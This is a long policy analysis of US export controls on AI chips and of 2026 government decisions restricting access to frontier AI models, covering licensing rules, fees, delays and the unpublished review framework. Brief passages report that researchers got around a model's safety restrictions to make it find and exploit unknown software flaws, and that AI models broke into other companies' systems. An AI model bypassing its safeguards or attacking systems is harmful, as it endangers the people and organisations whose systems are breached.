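Buyers in the middle group could also order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without those chips counting toward their country's limit. A company that wanted many more could apply for approval as a "validated end user", which required meeting published standards for security and reporting. An approved company based in an allied country could place up to 7 percent of its total AI computing power in any one country of the middle group.

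These criteria were precise, but some of them favoured incumbents. A limit set as a share of a company's total computing power allowed more chips to companies that already had more. A cloud provider with the equivalent of 2 million chips could put 140,000 of them in Malaysia as an approved user, while one with 20,000 could put only 1,400 there, even if its data centres were just as secure. The country limits also made applicants compete with each other, which export licensing usually avoids. Once a country had reached its limit, BIS would refuse further applications from companies without approved status, so early applicants would have had an advantage.

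In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies did not know during that time whether they still had to follow the parts that repeated earlier guidance.

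### Permission in return for revenue

The administration dealt with the main American suppliers directly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell China the H20 and the MI308, weaker chips that complied with the existing limits. In August the two companies agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from those sales in return for licences. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

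According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, President Trump said on December 8, 2025, that he would allow sales of much stronger chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, for a 25 percent fee.

Negotiation had two practical advantages. Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards and concluded that a standard is better when there are few cases, and here there were only two important exporters. An agreement is also easier to change than a worldwide rule when China develops better chips of its own.

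The fee is harder to justify as a condition of an export licence. Paying the Treasury 15 percent did not make selling the H20 to China any safer, so the government had no security reason to ask for the money. Unlike a bidder in an auction, a smaller chipmaker also had no way to look up the terms. The fee was legally doubtful too, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for considering a licence application.

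The agreements set the same percentage for Nvidia and AMD, so they are not evidence that officials preferred one company to the other. Any advantage they gave was over firms without an agreement.

### The conditions of January 2026

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put much of the December policy in writing. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Exporters first had to meet several conditions, including checks on the buyer's remote users, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

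| Condition | Who can most easily check it |
|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 | Anyone with the chip's specifications |
| Chip already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule | Anyone |
| Enough supply for American customers | The exporter, which certifies it |
| No diversion of factory capacity from American customers | The exporter, which certifies it |
| Independent testing in the United States | The laboratory |
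| A Chinese buyer that screens its own customers, including remote users | The buyer and BIS |

A chip above the TPP limit could not qualify for the easier, case-by-case review, whoever made it. An exporter that met every condition qualified for that review, but BIS officials could still refuse the licence.

BIS seems to have set the 21,000 threshold to fit particular products. AMD's MI325X, for example, scores about 20,900. The requirement that a chip already be on sale helped the same two companies. A start-up that launched an equally powerful chip in March 2026 would have faced a presumption of denial, although its chip posed no greater risk. BIS may have wanted to stop companies from designing new chips for China, but the requirement also excludes new chips designed for Americans.

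The location of the testing also mattered. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that only exports from the United States qualified, and that a company shipping the same chips to China from another country still faced the presumption of denial. Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, so their makers had to bring them into the United States before sending them to China. At the same time, the government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This apparently let it collect its share as an import tariff and avoid the ban on taxing exports.

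In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the bureau, said that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is an economic reason for a security decision, and officials can weigh both kinds of reason, but exporters could not tell from the rule how much either would count.

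### Who received licences

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of the resulting approvals. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The period starts before the January rule took effect, so officials may have approved some sales before the written conditions existed.

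*US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the committee highlighted four Chinese buyers, all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing. That list does not itself prohibit exports, and officials may have had evidence that these sales were safe. But they have not published their reasons, and preventing military use is one of the main purposes of the controls.

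Few of these chips had reached China by the summer. The committee's records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", and on July 14 Kessler told the committee that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Chinese government was also deciding case by case which imports to allow. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Tencent were receiving their first chips. Their American licences reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips each, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

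### Waiting for an answer

Between January and March 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, surveyed exporters about licence reviews by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In its report, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent of the companies that answered the question reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 33 percent reported at least 300 days. Only 22 percent said their reviews usually finished within the official limit of 90 days. BIS had reported an average of 38 days in fiscal 2023.

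The CSIS survey is small and probably overstates the delays. It received 31 substantive responses, and the percentages on waiting times match 15, 9 and 6 firms out of 27. Three industry associations distributed the questionnaire, and firms with complaints had more reason to fill it in. About two-thirds of the respondents were semiconductor companies, whose applications tend to be harder than the average application in 2023. The official time limit also excludes some waiting time, so a 180-day review does not always exceed it. Even so, the survey is good evidence that some large exporters were waiting far longer than they used to. More than three-quarters of respondents said that reviews had become slower in the past year.

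Companies that listed China as a main market reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others. Several said that BIS seemed to be holding applications for China at the last stage until its leaders decided on a policy. CSIS acknowledges that exports to China may raise harder security questions, but argues that BIS should tell applicants about any such hold so they can plan for it.

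Some exporters hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications. CSIS calls this an informal system of access that disadvantages smaller firms. The advantage resembles that of Marc Galanter's repeat players, whose contacts are most valuable when an agency stops answering ordinary enquiries. But 94 percent of the respondents to CSIS's survey had more than 500 employees, so the survey cannot show how much longer smaller firms waited.

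Other exporters were waiting months for decisions, but Nvidia may have been getting quick ones on its sales to China. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales.

Processing Nvidia's applications faster than other exporters' would not be enough to establish favouritism, because the President had announced that he wanted these sales and the other exporters were selling different products. AMD is a better comparison, and BIS has the dates needed to make it. If BIS also hurried applications for AMD's MI325X, it was favouring a policy rather than a company. If AMD's applications took much longer than Nvidia's for similar customers, that would be strong evidence of preferential treatment.

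### One official and the agreed cases

The delays began before the survey. In February 2025 many new applications went on hold, and BIS gave exporters no explanation. James Rockas, a political appointee, was acting under secretary for most of that month. Three people familiar with the matter said he had asked to examine many of the applications himself, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses*.

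A former senior export control official alleged in letters to the Senate Banking Committee that when the reviewing departments had already agreed on an application, staff were printing it out so that the acting under secretary could "personally decide the outcome". The former official argued that this violated the Export Control Reform Act.

Neither BIS nor the Commerce Department responded to the publication's requests for comment. The official who wrote the letters asked not to be named, and nobody has tested the legal claim in court. The evidence for the hold itself is better, because BIS's tracking website listed applications as "Hold Without Action" and officials began moving some of them forward at about the time Rockas left the post.

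If the allegation is true, one official could reverse a unanimous decision without going through any of the appeals in President Clinton's 1995 order. Nobody has shown that Rockas used this power to help a particular company. Every applicant was affected, though a large company could wait more easily than a small one.

A June 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office suggests that politics was not the only cause of delay. Between 2013 and 2024, the part of BIS that handles licences gained only one position, for a total of 218, while new controls on China and Russia increased its work. BIS had not prepared a long-term staffing plan since 2016. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* also reports that few people at the Defense and Energy departments could open the classified site where BIS keeps its assessments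 of foreign buyers.

Officials at other departments told the auditors that they had sometimes recommended a denial only to start the formal dispute process, which let them see more information about the application. Someone studying these objections later could easily mistake them for security concerns. The auditors also found that BIS sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting the departments. BIS might consider a condition redundant, but officials at other departments thought that removing it could increase the risk. The Commerce Department agreed with the auditors' recommendations.

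### The Megaspeed inquiry

Another allegation of preferential treatment concerns the investigation of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

In a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and, in May 2025, asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with the Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. By December 1, 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges.

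The New York Times reported a less flattering version in November 2026, based mostly on unnamed officials. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises it. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel allegedly told the BIS investigators by email that Kessler had given the company permission to contact them about the case. The investigators declined to meet and forwarded the emails. Later that year, Commerce stopped its own inquiry. Stanciuc (2026) connects the lawyer's emails to the halt in the headline *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*.

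The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". According to the Times's source, Kessler used the same words when he told the investigators how to handle the case, hours after they forwarded the emails. In their joint statement, the two departments complained about inaccurate reporting but did not say which reports were wrong or discuss the emails.

The emails and the pause may be unrelated. In the Times's account, Commerce stopped because the Justice Department asked it to, and an agency has good reason to step back when prosecutors take over. Handing a case to criminal prosecutors would also be an unlikely way to favour a supplier. A company's lawyers often contact investigators who have asked for its records, but an introduction from the head of the agency would be unusual. If Kessler introduced Nvidia, the company had access that a small exporter would probably lack, but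 that does not prove that the access changed the result.

The government may have moved slowly because Nvidia was involved. Singapore says it asked the United States for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance". Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged Commerce's handling of the matter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* reported that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and are already investigating the administration's licensing of Nvidia's sales. They could demand the emails and compare the case with investigations of other companies' customers. Until someone makes that comparison, the allegation of preferential treatment has only some circumstantial support.

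### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may still be able to use one in another country over the internet. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert by the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Shanghai.

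The Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of this gap on November 19, 2026. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre that was already doing so has 90 days to get a licence. The requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

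BIS set the threshold for a significant amount at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s or H200s, which have the same TPP. A data centre operator can work out that it needs no licence to rent 700 H200s to Chinese customers but does need one to rent 800. Operators must add up the chips in data centres that work together as one system. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators. Evasion of this kind makes officials reluctant to rely on thresholds alone.

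The threshold determines only who has to apply for a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, so an operator that wants to rent out 800 chips can calculate that it needs a licence but cannot tell in advance whether it will get one.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

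This exemption favours American cloud companies over their local rivals. That is partly related to the rule's purpose, because American authorities can investigate and punish an American parent more easily than a foreign one. But if two data centres in Kuala Lumpur have the same security and customers, and only one belongs to an American company, the other must wait for a licence. The FCC similarly reserved half of the cellular licences for telephone companies. In both cases, officials went by the type of company instead of judging the strength of its application. BIS could have offered the exemption to any operator that allowed inspections and accepted the same reporting duties.

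The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than BIS's own staff, apparently wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. Chipmakers may have found it harder to influence outside drafters through their usual contacts, but those drafters also had less experience of how exporters read and evade such rules.

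The government put the rule into force without first asking for public comment. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip that step, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment.

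## Government decisions on who may use AI models, June to December 2026

Until June 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves who could use their models. In April, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Such a model can help a hospital find and repair flaws in its own systems, but it can also help a criminal break in. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). By early May, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had GPT-5.5, a model with similar abilities.

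A company that holds a model back from general release has to choose who uses it first. Like most businesses, Anthropic and OpenAI could do this without publishing their criteria or explaining a refusal, and they could favour customers they already knew. But an organisation that one company turned away could try the other. When the government decides who gets access, the organisation may not have that option, because officials can restrict several companies at once.

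### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with AI developers for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities exceed a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes three ways a developer can cooperate with the government. It can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that will get the model early.

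Under the order, officials can see a model up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this as up to 30 days before the model's release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can use a model before everyone else, so the public may wait longer.

Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These purposes suggest that a water company has a better claim than a clothing retailer, but they do not help anyone choose between two water companies. As an analysis on Mondaq points out, the order contains no criteria for selecting partners. The order also does not explain how an organisation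 can apply, or who prevails if the developer wants a partner that officials do not.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. An earlier plan included a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026). Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the President could not have imposed licensing through this order anyway, because it invoked no statute giving him that power. Ten days after he signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models under export law.

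### The letters to Anthropic

Anthropic announced two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 9. On June 12 it received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these private letters to impose a licence requirement on a single company. This one required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have either model, and it counted Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States as foreign persons, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in its lawsuit for government records. The company could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

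According to press reports summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown, what led to the letter was another American company telling senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safety restrictions. Users could then have the models find flaws unknown to a program's makers and write code to exploit them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. Anthropic also complained that the government had not given specific details of its concern. It had to comply within ninety minutes without those details, whereas an importer that wanted a steel tariff exemption could read the objections to its request online.

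Officials relaxed the restrictions in stages over the next four weeks, and placed new ones on OpenAI.

| Date | Decision | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Commerce requires a licence for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts "certain trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5 | Selected American organisations can use Mythos 5; Fable 5 stays off |
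| June 26 | OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 at the government's request | A "small group of trusted partners" can use it |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts its controls on both Anthropic models | Anthropic can offer them again |
| July 8 | Officials agree to a broad launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI launches it the next day |

The June 26 letter also let foreign employees of Anthropic and the trusted partners use Mythos 5. Officials had meanwhile worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The controls lasted 18 days.

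### Whether using a model is an export

When a person in Toronto uses Fable 5, they send a question over the internet to a computer that runs the model and get an answer back. The model stays on that computer. To restrict the exchange under export law, Commerce had to treat it as an export.

The June 12 letter cited two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the agency require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

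The regulation is poorly suited to a worldwide ban. The letter applied to Canadians as much as to Russians, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but says nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country.

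The models may also not have been "technology" in the legal sense. The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce did not name any item for which Mythos or Fable was necessary.

The third problem concerns foreigners inside the United States. Under export rules, an American company that releases controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California has exported it to the engineer's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary user of Fable never receives such technology, because the user does not see the model's source code, design or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). BIS wrote in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily count as a release. The letter also departed from BIS's earlier advice that remote use was not an export.

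Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked it. The bill is weaker evidence than BIS's own statements, since sponsors may write a bill just to remove doubt about authority an agency already has.

The Harvard essay predicts that Commerce will cite distillation, in which a rival laboratory sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If a competitor can use enough answers to copy much of what the model can do, selling access starts to resemble handing over the technology.

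The essay answers by comparing access to a model with access to object code, the translated version of a programmer's source code that computers run. The same regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, although an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release. The comparison fits the wording of the rules well, but it would be less persuasive if distillation turned out to be far easier than reconstructing source code, a factual question the letter did not address.

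Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that an individual answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it explained how to make a controlled item. The user clearly receives the answer, but Commerce restricted the models themselves, regardless of what users asked. Commerce could also have looked for an entry on the control list, but the entry for model weights came from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had refused to enforce.

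### The Legion suit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government on June 23. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and other statutes.

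Legion sued the government rather than its supplier because, in Legion's words, Anthropic had complied "under threat of enforcement consequences". TechRadar's *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued* also reports Legion's argument that no entry on the control list covers access to a model that runs in the cloud. In an argument similar to Daniel Bernstein's in the 1990s, Legion also said in the complaint that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions in the interest of free expression.

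The suit does not appear to have produced a ruling. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, and judges generally decline to rule on an order that has ended, although they make exceptions when the government could easily repeat it. The 2018 Act also limits court review. Unless another case settles whether such orders are lawful, Commerce can send a similar letter to any AI company, which will have to decide within hours whether to obey.

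### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but it started with a limited preview at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news." The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reprints the announcement, in which OpenAI said that it had "shared" the preview partners' participation with the government.

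In other accounts, officials had a larger role. PYMNTS, a business news site, described the partners as "approved by the administration", and Protect Democracy calls them "government-vetted". If officials could strike names from OpenAI's list, they were deciding who could use the model, but if they only received the list, the company chose its own early users, as before.

OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. Later that month, Google said it had given officials access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

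The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, considers such cooperation "voluntary" in name only and argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The timing makes this a reasonable inference, since OpenAI accepted the request two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. But a careful company might also have agreed to a short delay because it shared the government's concern, and OpenAI has not said what it expected to happen if it refused.

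Some of the administration's usual allies agreed with the criticism. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that an order described as setting up voluntary testing had created involuntary preapproval. Broadcasters had been in a similar position under the FCC's "regulation by raised eyebrow" because they feared losing their licences. AI developers have no licence to lose, but they now know that Commerce can impose a licence requirement overnight.

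### What is known about the trusted partners

The government has not published the names of the trusted partners, their number or the grounds for choosing them. Anthropic described the organisations that regained Mythos 5 as a "set of U.S. organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure". That description gives their nationality but only a very broad sector, which could include a power company, a bank or an antivirus company. OpenAI said only that its group was small. In August, reporters could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

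Demand for places on the whitelist seems to have been high. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Applicants have no published form and no test to meet, so contacts in the administration or at an AI company probably help a great deal.

The head start was short in the two cases with known dates. The partners for Mythos 5 had government permission four days before Commerce lifted its controls, and the partners for GPT-5.6 had that model 13 days before the public. For a bank that wants to repair its own software, 13 days is a useful but temporary advantage. A security firm could gain more, because it could find flaws in its customers' systems, sell the repairs and sign contracts before its competitors had the model. Under the order, a future head start could last much longer.

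Nobody can yet test these choices for favouritism as Fotak and his co-authors tested the tariff exemptions. Researchers would need the names of all the organisations that asked for access, including those that did not get it. A list of partners alone would let outsiders check whether political donors were unusually common among them, but not whether the donors had better cases than unsuccessful applicants.

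The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholding it from the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. But the example is a fair criticism of the procedure, because the public would have no way of finding out.

### The unpublished framework

The order's deadline for the voluntary framework was August 1, and a White House official said the administration had met it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials presented the framework to a larger group of companies and said they did not plan to publish it.

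Public knowledge of its contents comes mostly from people who attended or heard about that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps to itself. According to Protect Democracy's filing, which relies on the same reporting, the developer would hold the model in a high-security environment during a 30-day review, log all access to it, and restrict its own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review.

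Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt from the review for now. This gives developers an incentive to avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, even though nobody can recall them if the model proves dangerous. Officials told companies they were considering extending the review to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

Protect Democracy asked four agencies on August 7 for the framework's text, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. It sued on September 1 after receiving no records. One agency had replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The nonprofit asked the court to order the records released by September 30 but does not appear to have obtained that order.

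Twenty-eight organisations wrote to the President on September 9 to ask him to publish the framework. They included Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government, and Public Citizen, a left-leaning consumer group. The letter argued that a framework known only to the largest companies "disadvantages the work of smaller and open-source labs" and could lead to regulatory capture (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). It also said that Congress needed to see the framework while considering its own AI rules. Several senators had already written to the administration with questions, according to the Center for American Progress.

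The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered and who had seen it. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's critique.

Officials had meanwhile told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, to pause its public reports while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal. The pause would have left developers with fewer public assessments from which to infer the government's standards.

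### The administration's case

The administration says it is cooperating with companies and does not license their models. The order describes the framework as voluntary and states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any requirement to get permission before releasing a model. The June 12 letter does not formally contradict this, because Commerce acted under export law and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact.

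The administration also presents the threat as urgent. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting critical infrastructure among the order's aims. If a model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs a power grid, a few weeks of early access could let defenders repair them before attackers get the same tool. A public consultation on the criteria would have taken longer. The threat became more credible in July, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then confirmed three similar incidents.

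Some of the relevant facts are secret. The classified benchmark measures how well a model can attack computer systems. If it were published, an enemy could learn which attacks American agencies consider most dangerous or cannot yet detect.

Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards also offers some support for discretion. Only a few companies make models this capable, and the technology changes within months, so a detailed rule might be out of date before it had been used enough to justify the work of drafting it. The restrictions were also brief. Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days, and OpenAI launched publicly less than two weeks after its preview.

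These are good reasons for a temporary power to act quickly, and for keeping the benchmark secret. They don't explain why the administration withholds the framework, which is unclassified and has already been described by officials to a group of companies. A White House official who discussed this with Axios mentioned no danger, and said only that officials would not "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified.

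The Next Web suggests a better argument against publishing the framework, which is that adversaries would learn what the government checks. But it says officials could publish who conducts the review and how long it takes without revealing the tests. The 28 organisations also accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework.

The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the companies best able to exploit the threshold are among those most likely to learn it. This weakens another possible defence of keeping it secret, which is that an AI company might train a model to score just under a public threshold, much as Hungarian agencies reduced their purchases to stay below a known limit.

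Urgency also became a weaker excuse over time. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the "opaque, almost vibes-based system" of June on a failure to prepare or hire experts. That may fairly describe an emergency in June, but by October the Trump administration had had a finished framework for more than two months.

### Secrecy and large firms

There is fairly good evidence that large firms received more information. Three of the largest developers commented on the draft, and AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as companies that know the details. According to The Next Web, Semafor reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations. But Forlini's sources said that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August 4 meeting. Both reports can be true if a few small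 companies attended and most did not. The White House says it is talking to "many more" companies than the three that saw the draft.

Unequal information does not show that officials have approved large firms' models more readily. No small developer has publicly shown that officials held back its model while letting a larger competitor release a similar one. Most small developers do not make state-of-the-art closed models, so for now the framework probably does not apply to them. A small company whose model falls outside the framework can release it without waiting for a review, which is an advantage.

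Secrecy most harms a developer that is approaching the threshold. Suppose a start-up spends $1 million a day and its only product is ready to sell. If it learns only then that the government wants 30 days to review the model, it must find $30 million before its first sale. A company that has read the framework faces the same delay, but it can raise the money or start the review in advance. A large developer can also cover its expenses with sales of older models while it waits, as the helicopter operators could in the invented drone contest.

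Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. Those companies' models would then reach the public without the testing that the order was meant to encourage, which would also weaken security.

Early access for customers may be a more serious problem than early knowledge for developers. Under the order, officials and developers choose partners together, and a developer will naturally suggest organisations it already sells to. A large bank with an OpenAI contract is more likely to hear about a preview than a rural hospital, even though the order lists rural hospitals among the organisations it is meant to help. Without the list of partners, nobody can say how often this has happened.

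Anthropic is one of the largest AI developers, yet it received the harshest decision of 2026. If officials treated companies unequally, politics is at least as likely an explanation as size. Early in the year, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over the use of its models on classified systems, and OpenAI soon signed its own contract for classified work. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, since Commerce had not explained why it restricted only that company's models.

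Other evidence counts against that theory. By early May, the White House was preparing guidance to help agencies use Anthropic's new models despite the Pentagon's declaration. Officials also restricted OpenAI two weeks after restricting Anthropic, which suggests they were worried about hacking and not only about one company. However, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a binding order that disabled products customers were already using.

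The reported method of getting around Anthropic's safety restrictions could justify that difference. Anthropic's case was more urgent if officials tried similar methods on the models OpenAI and Google already had on sale and the methods failed. If the methods also worked on those models, as Anthropic's statement implied, the government shut down one company's models and left its competitors' online with the same weakness. Commerce has not said whether it made the comparison.

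## Writing criteria for access to AI models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department chose two Anthropic models to restrict, barred every foreign person from accessing them, and lifted the restriction 18 days later. It published no criteria for any of these decisions, and each decision would need its own criteria. For example, a test of how well a model can break into computers does not help officials decide which of two water companies should get access to it, or how long everyone else should wait.

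### Which models to restrict

Officials can select models by the computing power used to train them, what they can do in tests, or the size of the company that made them.

Computing power is the easiest criterion to publish because it is a count of arithmetic operations that a developer can estimate before training starts. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The European Union uses a threshold a tenth as high, AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

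De Mooy would accept a threshold for the computing power used in training as a first screen, but not as a definition of danger. Developers can arrange their training to stay under it. Better methods let them build an equally capable model with less computing power, and a little extra training at the end can give a model new skills while barely adding to the total.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, also starts with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would count later modifications as well as the original training, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by training in stages. But the Commerce Department could only raise the threshold, not lower it. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. If a model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026, an equally capable model would take 5 × 10²⁵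 in 2028 and fall outside the law unless Congress changed it.

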